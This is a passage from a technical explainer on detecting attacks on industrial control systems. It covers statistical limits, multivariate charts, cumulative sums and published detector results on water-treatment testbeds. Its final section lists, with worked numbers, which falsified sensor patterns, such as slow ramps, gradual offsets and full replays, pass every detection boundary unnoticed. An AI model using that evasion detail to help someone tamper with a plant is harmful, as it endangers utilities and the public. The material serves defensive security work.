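3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ, which reflects their typical size, and a shape ξ, which reflects how quickly large excesses become rare.
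4. Choose an acceptable probability q that a normal reading crosses the limit, and calculate the limit.

If N of the n readings exceed u, the limit is:

upper boundary = u + (σ ÷ ξ) × [(q × n ÷ N)^(−ξ) − 1]

When ξ is zero, this becomes u + σ × ln[N ÷ (q × n)]. The third step relies on a theorem from the 1970s, which shows that for most common distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as u rises. The engineers also have to assume that the same mechanism causes small and large peaks.

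Suppose a sensor reads pressure once a minute, 1% of its readings exceed 4.3 bar, by 0.1 bar on average, and the plant's operators will accept one false alarm a year. With ξ = 0, the limit is 5.2 bar. If the average excess stays the same, the limit is 4.8 bar for ξ = −0.2 and 6.1 bar for ξ = 0.2.

Four weeks of data may not be enough to tell these cases apart. The data contain about 400 readings above 4.3 bar, but if each surge lasts ten minutes, those readings come from only 40 surges. With 40 independent excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.16, almost as large as the difference between the cases. A limit of 6.1 bar might also exceed what the pipe can withstand, so the boundary value must not be higher than the pipe's safety limit.

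The method adds nothing for the tank's level, because the controller already stops the filling at 80 cm and a correct fit would put the upper boundary at the same value.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way of correcting a quantile for a short record. The engineers set aside some normal data that they did not use to build the baseline and compute a score for each item, such as the size of its residual. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the score at this rank as the boundary:

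rank = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the next normal score is equally likely to take any rank among the others, the chance that it exceeds the boundary is at most α, whatever the distribution. The same reasoning gives the chance of 2 ÷ (n + 1) that a new reading falls outside the old range.

Suppose the plant has recorded the peak flow in 20 filter washes and accepts a false alarm in 5% of washes. The rank is 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the boundary is the highest recorded peak. The probability that the next wash exceeds it is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the engineers had taken the 19th of the 20 values as the 95% quantile, the probability would have been 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

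For a false alarm in 1% of washes, the rank would be 21, but there are only 20 scores. The plant would need at least 99 washes before the method gave any boundary. Getting no boundary is useful here, because an ordinary quantile function would return a number from the 20 washes without any warning.

The guarantee fails when normal operation changes, because new scores are then no longer equally likely to take any rank. Turrin and colleagues found that the readings of most SWaT sensors shifted between the two recordings, which suggests that such a change could happen within days. The guarantee also applies only to the average false alarm rate. A rate of 5% over the whole week could mean no false alarms from Monday to Saturday and a rate of 35% on Sundays, when demand follows a different pattern.

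### Limits on speed and duration

A reading can stay within its range but change too fast, or not change at all. Engineers can use the same methods to set limits on the change between readings. The tank's level changes by between −1 and +2 cm a minute. With a margin of half that range on each side, the limits are −2.5 and +3.5 cm a minute. If an attacker suddenly adds 5 cm to the reading while the tank is filling at 2 cm a minute, the reading jumps by 7 cm in a minute and raises an alarm, even if it is below 80 cm. If the attacker adds the same 5 cm over ten minutes, the reading rises by only 2.5 cm a minute and raises no alarm.

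A frozen reading also passes this check, because a change of zero is within the limits. A limit on how long the valve stays open can catch it indirectly. The valve normally stays open for 15 minutes, or about 17 on a busy morning, so the same margin gives limits of 14 and 18 minutes. If an attacker freezes the reading at 62 cm six minutes after the valve opens, the valve passes the 18-minute limit 12 minutes later, when the true level is 86 cm and the tank is 17 minutes from overflowing.

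The same limit detects the attack that moves the set values to 60 and 70 cm, because the valve then closes after only five minutes. Duration limits only work for signals with a few clear states. A noisy level reading rarely repeats exactly, so the time it spends at one value is of little use for detecting attacks.

### False alarms from many signals

A false alarm rate that seems low for one signal can be unacceptable for a plant. If each signal raises a false alarm with probability p at each time step, and the signals are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

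1 − (1 − p)^number of signals

If limits are set three standard deviations from the mean, a normally distributed signal falls outside them in 0.27% of readings. With 51 independent signals, the number in SWaT, at least one would be outside its limits 13% of the time. At one reading a second, the plant would have a false alarm in about 11,000 of the 86,400 seconds in a day.

Signals in a plant depend on one another, which can change this figure. If all 51 always crossed their limits together, the rate would stay at 0.27%. The rate can't exceed 51 × 0.27%, or 13.8%, no matter how the signals depend on one another.

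To bring the rate for the whole plant back to 0.27%, the engineers would have to limit each signal to 0.0053%, which requires limits of about 4.0 standard deviations. To get one false alarm a week from the whole plant, they would need limits of about 5.5 standard deviations. These figures rely heavily on the assumption that each signal follows a bell curve, and hardly any record is long enough to check this so far from the mean. A margin based on the observed range avoids that assumption, but the engineers then have to count the false alarms on data they didn't use to set the limits.

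### Four simple rules on SWaT

Before 2022, researchers had rarely checked how much such limits could do by themselves. Wolsing and colleagues reviewed 70 publications on detectors that learn from the normal data of SWaT, WADI or HAI. In 44 of them, the detector was a neural network. A few included a range check as part of something larger, but Wolsing and colleagues found none that had tested one alone. They then built four rules, each of which learns limits for one signal at a time:

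- MinMax is the range check described above.
- Gradient checks how fast the value changes.
- Steadytime checks whether the signal stays at one value for longer or shorter than it did in the record.
- Histogram counts how often each value occurs in a window about as long as one process cycle, and compares the counts with those in the record.

All four use the margin of half the range. Steadytime and Histogram apply only to signals with at most ten different values, such as valve and pump states.

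Of the 36 attacks on SWaT, MinMax found 23, Gradient 25, Steadytime 14 and Histogram 13. Together they found 27, or 75%. Wolsing and colleagues collected the published results of twelve complex detectors, which had found between 13 and 32 attacks, and 25 on average. Four of the twelve did better than the simple rules. Together the twelve missed only one attack, but each of the nine attacks that the simple rules missed was also missed by at least one complex detector. Other studies had repeatedly reported four of these nine as undetectable.

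The number of attacks found is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. Wolsing and colleagues counted an alarm as false if it didn't overlap with any attack. Over the four days of test data, MinMax raised 9 false alarms, Gradient 64, Steadytime 4 and Histogram none. The combination raised 23, about six a day, which is fewer than the methods' separate total because overlapping alarms merged into one. The neural network Seq2SeqNN, which Wolsing and colleagues ran themselves, raised 37 and found 26 attacks. PASAD, which looks for departures from a signal's recurring patterns, raised 14 but found only 16 attacks.

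Some of the false alarms came from the unstable periods after attacks, which SWaT labels as normal. MinMax kept raising alarms while the readings settled, and Gradient often raised one when a value jumped back. An operator would probably count these alarms as part of the same incident.

Common scores such as F1 can also mislead. Gradient found the most attacks of the four rules, but its F1 score was only 0.01 because it raises an alarm only at the moment a value jumps, while F1 is higher when alarms last for the whole attack. MinMax scored 0.78, and Steadytime scored 0.81 despite finding only 14 attacks. Gradient would be the better choice for an operator who wants to know that something has happened, if its false alarms were tolerable.

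Wolsing later repeated the analysis with slightly different results. MinMax found 24 attacks and Gradient found 26. The two combined still found 27, with 18 false alarms. He also added Invariant, the detector that searches for rules linking several signals. It found 31 attacks but raised 185 false alarms.

### The same rules on other plants

Wolsing and colleagues applied the rules without adjustment to WADI, HAI and WDT, a dataset from a water distribution test installation. The complex detectors each needed extensive manual tuning. The table gives the 2022 results. For each plant, it includes the best of the three complex detectors they compared (Seq2SeqNN, PASAD and TABOR).

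| Dataset | Attacks found by range alone | Attacks found by all four rules | False alarms from all four | Best complex detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | 50% | 64% | 9 | Seq2SeqNN, 57% |
| WDT | 8% | 22% | 3 | TABOR, 18% |
| HAI | 86% | 86% | 26 | TABOR, 70% |

The results on WDT were poor partly because some of its attacks, such as network scanning, don't target the process, so limits on process data have little chance of finding them. On HAI, the other three rules added nothing to the number of attacks that MinMax found, and they raised the number of false alarms from 7 to 26.

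A count of false alarms is not enough without their length. TABOR scored 70% on HAI and raised only seven false alarms, but they were very long. Its alarms covered more than 270,000 readings outside the attacks, and only 2% of the readings it flagged belonged to an attack.

The advantage of simple rules over complex detectors is less clear in Wolsing's later results. On WADI, Seq2SeqNN matched the simple rules at 64%. On HAI, the rules led clearly, with 88% against 50% for Invariant. On the simulated BATADAL network, the rules found 71% of the attacks with 4 false alarms, while Invariant found all of them with 865. An operator could hardly use a detector with that many false alarms, so the simple rules remain the better choice there despite the attacks they miss.

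### The case for simple limits

The strongest practical argument for these rules is that an operator can understand the alarm. "Tank level 97 cm, limit 95 cm" shows which sensor to check and how far its reading is over the limit. A neural network that combines 51 signals may produce a single score with no obvious cause. On SWaT, MinMax correctly identified the attacked sensor or actuator in 18 attacks, and Gradient did so in 21.

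Simple limits are also easier to maintain. If the utility replaces a pump, the engineers can relearn only the limits for the affected signals. They can correct the limits for irregular signals by hand, as suggested earlier, which isn't practical with the weights of a neural network. On one core of a laptop, training took less than 90 seconds even on the largest dataset, and checking a row of readings took a fraction of a millisecond. Nearly a quarter of the publications that Wolsing and colleagues reviewed used methods that required graphics processors.

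Research outside industrial security gives some support for simple methods. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reported no knowledge of any paper with forceful, reproducible evidence that deep learning beats much simpler methods, but noted that this lack of evidence doesn't show that deep learning has no advantage. Sarfraz and colleagues later found that simple methods matched or beat several published neural networks on SWaT and WADI. However, their best simple method combined all the signals and their plain range test did badly, so their results support simple calculations more than looking at one signal at a time.

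### Crude attacks in the test data

The good results may be due more to the kind of attacks than to the quality of the rules. Wolsing and colleagues found that many attacks in SWaT pushed a value far outside its usual range, froze it or made it jump. They built the four rules partly from these patterns, so SWaT wasn't an independent test of the rules. The results on HAI are better evidence, since the rules worked there without changes.

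Wolsing's experiment with different margins also suggests that SWaT's attacks are crude. With a margin five times the default, a signal's limits lie two and a half times its recorded range beyond each end of that range. For the tank, the upper limit would be 155 cm, well above the rim. MinMax still scored about as well on SWaT with margins that large as with the default, so much of what it detects must lie very far from normal. However, the F1 score gives long attacks more weight, so a few long, extreme attacks could account for most of this result.

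Wolsing and colleagues reply that real attacks can be crude too. They cite the reported 2021 attack on a water plant in Florida, in which someone raised the sodium hydroxide setting about a hundredfold. A simple limit would have caught that immediately. This is a good reason to install simple limits first, but we can't tell from one incident how common such attacks are. Wolsing and colleagues leave open whether their rules are generally sufficient or the test attacks are too easy.

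Sarfraz and colleagues suspect that some attacks in the test data are too easy to detect and others too hard, because very different detectors tend to find the same attacks and miss the same ones. If they are right, adding another similar detector may increase the number of alarms without finding many more attacks. They also say researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark.

Wolsing points out that an attacker could evade the rules by manipulating several values at once, because each rule checks only one signal. In the tank, a falsified level that rises and falls on schedule would pass every limit on level, speed and duration, even if the flow meters showed far more water coming in than going out.

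## Boundaries for several signals together and over time

A detector can catch a falsified tank level that rises and falls on schedule only by comparing it with other signals, such as flow meter readings. Limits on single readings also don't account for earlier readings, so a deviation slightly too small to cross them can continue for hours without an alarm. Both problems weaken the fourth premise, that attacks push data outside the boundaries. Engineers can reduce these problems by setting boundaries on combinations of signals and on the total deviation that builds up over time.

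### Two meters on the same pipe

Suppose a plant measures the flow before and after a filter. Both readings rise and fall with demand, with a correlation of 0.95. The engineers standardise them, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above that meter's mean. A busy morning might give the pair (2, 2). If an attacker falsifies the second meter, the pair might become (2, −2). Both pairs fall within limits of three standard deviations on each meter.

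The Mahalanobis distance, which the minimum covariance determinant estimates robustly, tells the pairs apart. For two standardised signals x and y with correlation ρ, its square is:

squared distance = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

This gives 0.4 ÷ 0.0975, or about 4.1, for (2, 2) and 15.6 ÷ 0.0975, or 160, for (2, −2). If the two signals jointly follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of normal pairs exceed 11.8, so a limit of 11.8 has the same false alarm rate as three standard deviations on one signal. The busy morning is well below this limit and the falsified pair is far above it, because the two meters' readings are usually close. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a difference of 4 is more than twelve standard deviations.

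The joint limit is looser than the separate limits in some directions. A pair of (3.1, 3.1) exceeds both separate limits, but its squared distance is 9.9, so it falls within the joint limit, which allows for very busy mornings. Engineers should therefore keep the separate limits too, especially where high flow is itself a problem.

Hotelling's T² is the same squared distance with the means and covariances estimated from the training record. PRIMER-e describes it as a test of whether a new reading comes from the same multivariate normal distribution as the earlier ones. Its limit has to allow for errors in the estimates:

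limit = [p(n + 1)(n − 1) ÷ (n(n − p))] × F

Here p is the number of signals, n is the number of independent readings in the record, and F is a quantile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. For the two meters and a false alarm rate of 0.27%, the limit is 18.5 with 20 readings and 11.9 with 1,000.

Covering more signals takes much more data. The covariance matrix for two signals has three distinct numbers, while the matrix for SWaT's 51 signals has 1,326. With 51 readings or fewer, the matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. Even a long record may not be enough, because a week of readings taken once a second can hold only as much information as a few thousand independent ones.

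The distance also measures only straight-line relationships between values at the same moment. In the tank, the level passes evenly through every height from 50 to 80 cm whether the valve is open or closed, so the correlation between valve and level is zero. The valve determines how the level changes, so the engineers would have to add the change in level as another signal to make the distance sensitive to a frozen reading.

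### The same comparison on HAI

Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, measured how much the covariances add to the individual deviations, using an edition of the HAI dataset with 14 attacks. They wanted to find out whether attacks leave a measurable trace in process data, not to build a detector. They standardised 65 signals and computed two scores for each second of test data. One was the root mean square of the 65 deviations, which ignores how signals move together. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, computed with a covariance matrix that was regularised (adjusted to make its inverse stable).

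Each score had a threshold that 5% of the normal test readings exceeded. The root mean square exceeded its threshold in 37.1% of the attack readings, and the Mahalanobis distance in 79.4%. Flowerday and colleagues suggest that control loops carry the effects of an attack to other signals, which would explain why a joint measure does better.

The improvement is large, but a plant could not use this threshold. Flagging 5% of the normal readings in 15 hours of test data produces about 43 minutes of false alarms, and only about half of the readings that the Mahalanobis distance flagged belonged to attacks. A stricter threshold might shrink or widen the gap between the two scores.

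The thresholds also came from the test data, which a utility wouldn't have in advance. The root mean square can't average more than 1 on the data used to calculate the means and standard deviations. It averaged 3.92 on the normal test readings, so at least some signals had moved well away from the baseline. Thresholds learned from the training record would probably have produced a false alarm rate far above 5%.

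### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces many related signals to a few patterns of joint movement. To monitor a plant with it, engineers take these steps:

1. Standardise each signal.
2. Find the combination of signals that varies most in the training record, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These are the principal components.
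3. Keep the first few, which together account for most of the variation.
4. For each new reading, calculate its score on every component kept, square it, divide by that component's usual variance, and add up the results. This is T² within the model.
5. Rebuild the reading from those scores alone and add up the squared differences between the actual and rebuilt values. This is Q, also called the squared prediction error.

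For the two flow meters, the first component is their common rise and fall, which accounts for 97.5% of the variation. The second is the difference between them. If the engineers keep only the first, the two pairs score as follows:

| Pair | Squared Mahalanobis distance (limit 11.8) | T² within the model (limit 9) | Q (limit 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 160 | 0 | 8 |

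A high T² means the plant is following a familiar pattern to an unusual extent, and a high Q means the signals have departed from that pattern. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) therefore recommends using both. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), which applies the method to attacks on process control, points out that an operator then has only two charts to watch, regardless of the number of signals.

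*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses PCA to monitor a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm prompts a language model to propose a repair. The 42 monitored signals are 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. Controller outputs matter because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For instance, if the tank leaks, the level still moves between 50 and 80 cm, but the valve stays open longer.

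Vyas and Mercangöz trained the model on 3,040 samples, about 25 hours of simulated operation, and kept 23 components, which explained 95.6% of the variation. In theory, 1% of normal samples should have a T² above 42.1. The 99th percentile of the training samples was 67.9, because the data included disturbances and periods of reduced throughput and did not follow a bell curve. They used the higher figure because the theoretical limit would have raised too many false alarms even on the training data. They also wait for three consecutive samples over a limit before confirming a fault, which filters out brief spikes but delays every alarm.

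### Predicting a reading from other signals

Where engineers know how one signal depends on others, they can predict it and set a boundary on the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. For the tank, they can predict the level from the last level and the two flows. Suppose the inlet meter reads 60 litres a minute and the outlet meter 20, while a falsified level reading falls on schedule by 1 cm a minute. The net inflow of 40 litres a minute should raise the level by 2 cm a minute, so the residual is −3 cm a minute, outside its boundary of ±1 cm a minute. This check works as long as the attacker hasn't also falsified the flow readings to match.

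The prediction also depends on how much weight the model gives the last reported level. If an attacker adds 5 cm to the level reading and keeps it there, a model that starts from the last reading has one residual of 5 cm. Its residuals then return to normal, because the false readings still rise and fall by the right amounts. A model that adds up the flows without using the level sensor would keep showing a gap of 5 cm. But its errors would accumulate, and an error of 0.25 cm a minute in the assumed flows would put its prediction off by 15 cm after an hour.

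A Kalman filter predicts the next reading from a model of the process, then corrects its estimate of the plant's state by part of the residual, the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) combines the residuals of all the sensors into one number, their squared Mahalanobis distance. In normal operation with normally distributed noise, this distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the alarm limit for any chosen false alarm rate. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test in a system that lets a regulator verify a utility's alarms without seeing its process data.

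Neural networks can make the prediction when nobody has written down the equations. In *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predict both sensor values and network traffic, and judge each by the gap between predicted and actual values. An autoencoder instead reconstructs the current readings, much as PCA rebuilds them from a few components. In either case, engineers should set the boundary using normal data they did not use to fit the model, because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data it was fitted to. They should also recalculate the boundary when the process changes.

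### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a relationship that holds throughout normal operation, usually written as an if-then rule. For the tank, one rule could be that if the inlet valve has been open for a minute with the pump running, the level must be higher than it was a minute ago. A frozen reading breaks this rule within a minute, and the operator can see why the alarm went off.

Such a rule is less precise than a prediction. If an attacker makes the reported level rise by 0.5 cm a minute instead of 2, the rule still holds. A tank that starts at 50 cm overflows after 35 minutes, when the reported level is only 67.5 cm. The residual of −1.5 cm a minute would have crossed its boundary immediately.

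Engineers can write invariants from a plant's design or let software search for them. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, illustrates the search with a tank much like this one, where the software might find that the level is below its maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. But a rule may hold in the training record only by coincidence. That may be one reason Invariant, the detector that uses such a search, raised so many false alarms on SWaT.

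Rules written by experts can also miss attacks and raise false alarms. In *GeCos Replacing Experts* (2025), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues collected 63 published rules for SWaT. One requires the inflow meter to read more than 0.1 when the inlet valve is open. They dropped 14 rules as duplicates and another 16 because those raised too many false alarms. The remaining 33 found 19 of the 36 attacks, with three false alarms. These rules need no training data, but they cover only the relationships that somebody thought to write down.

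### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum detects deviations that are too small to cross a limit individually but continue for a long time. With r(t) as the residual at time t, the rule is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − b)

The sum S starts at zero. At each step, the detector adds the size of the latest residual and subtracts a constant, b. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. S can't fall below zero, so a long period of small residuals doesn't delay the alarm for a later attack.

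The constant b has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, or the sum will grow until it raises an alarm even without an attack. A larger b makes the detector less sensitive to small deviations. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones, because more excess has to accumulate before an alarm.

Suppose the tank's residuals normally average 0.2 cm in size, b is 0.4 cm and the threshold is 2 cm. An attacker falsifies the level so that every residual is 0.8 cm. No residual crosses the boundary of ±1 cm, but the sum grows by 0.4 cm a minute and exceeds the threshold in the sixth minute. By then the reported level is off by 4.8 cm.

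After an attack ends, the sum takes time to fall. If this attack lasted an hour, the sum would reach 24 cm and then fall by 0.2 cm a minute, so the alarm would continue for nearly two more hours. Murguia and Ruths avoid this by resetting the sum to zero after each alarm, while other detectors cap it slightly above the threshold.

They also apply the rule to several sensors at once by adding up the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals instead of |r|. In normal operation, that distance averages exactly the number of sensors, so b must be more than 10 for ten sensors. If b is only slightly above that, a small error in the estimated noise can make the sum grow even without an attack.

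### How long an alarm takes

Statisticians compare such rules by their average run length, the average number of readings until an alarm. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, gives these values for independent, normally distributed readings:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Limit of three standard deviations on each reading | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
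| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

At one reading a minute, the cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 minutes, compared with 44 for a limit on each reading, and it raises slightly fewer false alarms. The limit on each reading is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. According to the textbook, engineers often use both together.

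Both rules in the table would raise several false alarms a day at that rate. If only one a week is acceptable, the cumulative sum's advantage grows. The limit on each reading must then be about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, and it detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 520 readings on average. By a standard approximation, a cumulative sum with the same false alarm rate detects the shift after about 16 readings.

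The table is for a slightly different version of the rule, which keeps one sum for upward deviations and another for downward ones. At each step it subtracts half a standard deviation, which is half the shift the engineers want to detect quickly, and its threshold is five standard deviations. Adding up absolute residuals is less sensitive, because ordinary noise in both directions adds to the sum, so b has to be larger. With b set one standard deviation above the mean of the absolute residuals, the sum grows steadily only when the residual shifts by more than about 1.3 of its own standard deviations.

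Independence between successive residuals matters more for a cumulative sum than for a limit on each reading. A flow model that is slightly wrong all morning produces small residuals in the same direction, and their sum grows as it would during an attack. Engineers can allow for this by setting the threshold above the highest value the sum reaches over the whole training record.

### GeCo

*GeCos Replacing Experts*, by Wolsing and colleagues, presents GeCo, a detector that combines learned equations with a cumulative sum. Writing the equations by hand can be very slow. The paper cites a case in which experts from Singapore's public utility worked for months on a model of SWaT without success.

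For each signal, GeCo tries to predict the next value from the current one and up to three other signals. It tests every combination, both as a weighted sum and as a product, and keeps the equation with the smallest mean squared error. For the level of SWaT's first tank, it found:

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This is the tank equation used throughout this example, recovered from data alone. An engineer can check it by comparing the two flow coefficients, which should be equal for a tank with a constant floor area and differ here by less than 3%.

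GeCo fits its equations to the first 80% of the training record, then calculates residuals over the whole record. For each signal, it sets b to the average absolute residual plus one standard deviation. The threshold is the highest cumulative sum in the training record multiplied by a safety factor. In one SWaT attack, which forced a pump to stay off, the individual residuals did not clearly reveal the attack, but their cumulative sum crossed the threshold.

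Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors, including the four simple rules from the previous section. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, followed by the number of false alarms. They did not count an alarm as false if it came within 60 seconds of an attack, so some false alarm counts are lower than those given earlier.

| Detector | SWaT (36 attacks) | WADI (14) | HAI (50) | BATADAL (14) |
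|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 31 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 45 / 8 | 14 / 0 |
| Four simple rules | 27 / 18 | 9 / 8 | 44 / 4 | 10 / 4 |
| Invariant | 31 / 182 | 6 / 2 | 25 / 12 | 14 / 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 27 / 36 | 9 / 7 | 13 / 14 | 2 / 1 |
| TABOR | 20 / 27 | 8 / 3 | 23 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
| PASAD | 16 / 14 | 5 / 3 | 8 / 51 | 11 / 32 |

GeCo found the most attacks on every dataset, tying with Invariant on two. Across all four, it found 101 of 114 attacks with 12 false alarms, while the simple rules found 90 with 34 false alarms. Limits on single signals can therefore detect much of what GeCo detects, and GeCo's larger improvement is in false alarms. On HAI, however, it found only one more attack than the simple rules and raised twice as many false alarms.

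The results for the rival detectors come from reimplementations, which may perform worse than the originals. Invariant's developers reported finding every attack on WADI, but the version in this comparison found 6 of 14. GeCo's safety factor was between 1.3 and 1.5 on three datasets but about 8 on HAI. Wolsing and colleagues recommend starting at 1.5, and a utility without recorded attacks would have had little reason to raise it as high as 8.

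GeCo ran with default settings in a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical process. After training on 5.5 hours of data, it detected all five attacks, including three designed to be subtle, with no false alarms. Five attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, but this test is better evidence that the method carries over to a new plant than results with settings chosen for each dataset.

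### What the joint boundaries cost

T² and Q each combine many signals into one number, so after an alarm someone has to work out which signal caused it. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from the same textbook, lists identifying the nature of the problem as a basic requirement for these charts. Vyas and Mercangöz rank the signals by how much each contributes to the two statistics.

This ranking can't always identify the false sensor. When the two flow meters read (2, −2), each contributes 4 to the Q of 8, so they tie. If a third, equally related meter on the pipe reads 2, the contributions become 1.8 for each of the two true meters and 7.1 for the false one. Redundant sensors therefore help find the cause as well as detect the problem, which is another reason to keep near-duplicate signals.

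GeCo's alarms are easier to trace because each signal has its own equation. Wolsing and colleagues mapped each signal to the others in its equation, and the alarms were on average half a step on this map from the attacked signal. They also showed six engineers alarms from three attacks and one false alarm. The engineers misread only one of the 18 attack cases. Three recognised the false alarm, and two others said they could find no attack. The engineers came from the researchers' own contacts and looked at one simple tank, so alarms could be harder to interpret in a control room with dozens of interacting signals.

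GeCo needs less data than a full covariance matrix because each equation has only a few coefficients. Its F1 score on BATADAL hardly changed when it was trained on a tenth of the data. But GeCo needs far more computing than the simple rules. On a machine with 128 processor threads, training took about 15 hours on SWaT and 47 days on WADI. WADI has about two and a half times as many signals as SWaT, but roughly 42 times as many candidate equations. Engineers can shorten the search by considering only signals from nearby equipment, but they may miss unexpected dependencies.

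Each method also adds settings to choose. PCA requires the number of components and two limits, and a cumulative sum requires b and a threshold for every signal. A utility without attack data can tune these settings only to limit false alarms.

Once single signals have limits, a sensible next step is to add equations the engineers already know, such as the water balance of each tank, and track the cumulative sum of their residuals. A tank's water balance needs only the floor area and two flow meters, and an operator can check an alarm by measuring the water. Searching for more equations or modeling the whole plant makes more sense where the known equations still leave important signals unchecked.

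## Which attacks leave the normal range and which stay inside it

The fourth premise is that attacks push the data outside the boundaries. The earlier sections have given the tank five of them:

- The level reading should stay between 47 and 84 cm.
- It should change by between −2.5 and +3.5 cm a minute.
- The valve should stay open for between 14 and 18 minutes.
- The residual, calculated from the last reading and the usual flows, should stay within ±1 cm.
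- The cumulative sum of the residuals, after subtracting 0.4 cm each minute, should stay below 2 cm.

Some attacks cross several of these at once and others cross none.

### Seven patterns on one tank

Extreme values are the easiest to catch. If an attacker makes the reading drop to 10 cm when the water is at 65 cm, the controller opens the valve and stops the pump, as it would for a nearly empty tank. The tank overflows about 18 minutes later. But the first false reading is far below 47 cm, so the operators have almost all of that time to respond.

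A sudden jump in the level reading can stay within the range. Suppose the reading drops from 78 to 52 cm while the tank is filling. The controller then keeps the valve open until the reading gets back to 80 cm, when the water is actually at about 106 cm. The drop briefly crosses the limits on speed and on the residual, which raises one alarm, and the reading then rises at its usual rate. If an operator dismisses that alarm as a glitch, a second alarm comes four minutes later, when the valve has been open for 18 minutes.

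A frozen reading crosses the residual boundary within a minute if the water should be moving. A sensor can also stop sending readings. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for monitoring water quality, includes both frozen and missing readings in its definition of a denial-of-service attack. Its frozen values are never zero, so an engineer who looks only for zeros or gaps would miss them.

Whether a slow ramp is detected depends on its slope. In the previous section's example, the reading goes wrong by 0.8 cm a minute, and the cumulative sum catches it in the sixth minute. If the reading falls behind by only 0.3 cm a minute, the sum never grows, because 0.3 is less than the 0.4 cm subtracted at each step. The valve stays open for 17.6 minutes, which is also allowed. The error keeps growing from one filling to the next, and after about two hours and 20 minutes the tank overflows without an alarm.

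The engineers can't simply tighten the limits to exclude this ramp. The busy morning described earlier produces a residual of −0.25 cm a minute, the ramp produces one of −0.3 cm a minute, and both have a cycle of about 41 minutes. Any limit on these quantities that allows the busy morning will come close to allowing the attack. With a meter on the outlet, the engineers could account for the busy morning and set a much tighter limit on the residual that remains.

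A small constant offset doesn't push the reading past any boundary value if the attacker adds it gradually. When the reading is 5 cm too low, the controller keeps the actual water level between 55 and 85 cm instead of between 50 and 80 cm. The attack goes undetected, but it does no harm because these levels are well within what the next treatment stage needs.

In a replay, the attacker records normal readings and feeds them back later. If the attacker holds the inlet valve open and replays only the level, the inlet meter shows water flowing in while the recorded level falls, so a residual based on the meters leaves its normal range. If the attacker also replays the valve state and both flows, all the signals agree and nothing crosses a boundary.

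Finally, the attacker can send a legitimate command at the wrong time, such as "open" when the valve should close. The sensor still reports the true level, so its reading passes 84 cm about two minutes later, 18 minutes before the tank overflows. A rule that the valve must be closed above 80 cm would trigger sooner.

| Pattern | Example on the tank | First boundary crossed | Time until the alarm |
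|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value | Reading drops to 10 cm | Range, speed, residual and cumulative sum | None |
| Sudden jump | Reading drops from 78 to 52 cm | Speed, residual and cumulative sum | None |
| Frozen reading | Reading stays at 62 cm during filling | Residual | 1 minute |
| Slow ramp | Reading falls behind by 0.8 cm a minute | Cumulative sum | 6 minutes |
| Slower ramp | Reading falls behind by 0.3 cm a minute | None | No alarm before the tank overflows |
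| Small constant offset | Reading 5 cm too low, introduced over ten minutes | None | No alarm |
| Replay of one signal | Old level readings with the valve held open | Residual, if the plant meters its flows | Once the recorded level starts to fall |
| Replay of all signals | Old level, valve and flow readings | None | No alarm |
| Command at the wrong time | Valve held open at 80 cm | Range | 2 minutes |

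An attack may leave the normal range in one signal but stay inside it in another. In *Security in Process*, Duque Anton and Garth (2019) compared each stretch of SWaT data with the most similar stretch elsewhere in the record. All ten attacks in the period stood out in one tank's level readings, but noise hid one of them in a pressure signal from the filter-washing equipment.

### Attack patterns mined from SWaT

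SWaT's organisers designed its 36 attacks by hand, which was slow, and some had no effect on the plant. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the recording of those attacks to generate many more. It applies association rule mining, which retailers use to find goods that customers often buy together. Here it finds combinations of valve, pump and flow states that occur together.

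Umer and colleagues selected 15 of the 51 signals and reduced each to two states, such as open or closed, and flow or no flow. The search gave 835,020 candidate patterns. Most described normal operation, because an attack on one part of the plant leaves the rest working as usual. They therefore mined about 4.5 million rules from normal data in the same way and deleted every candidate that matched one. This removed 86% of the candidates and left 117,960 attack patterns.

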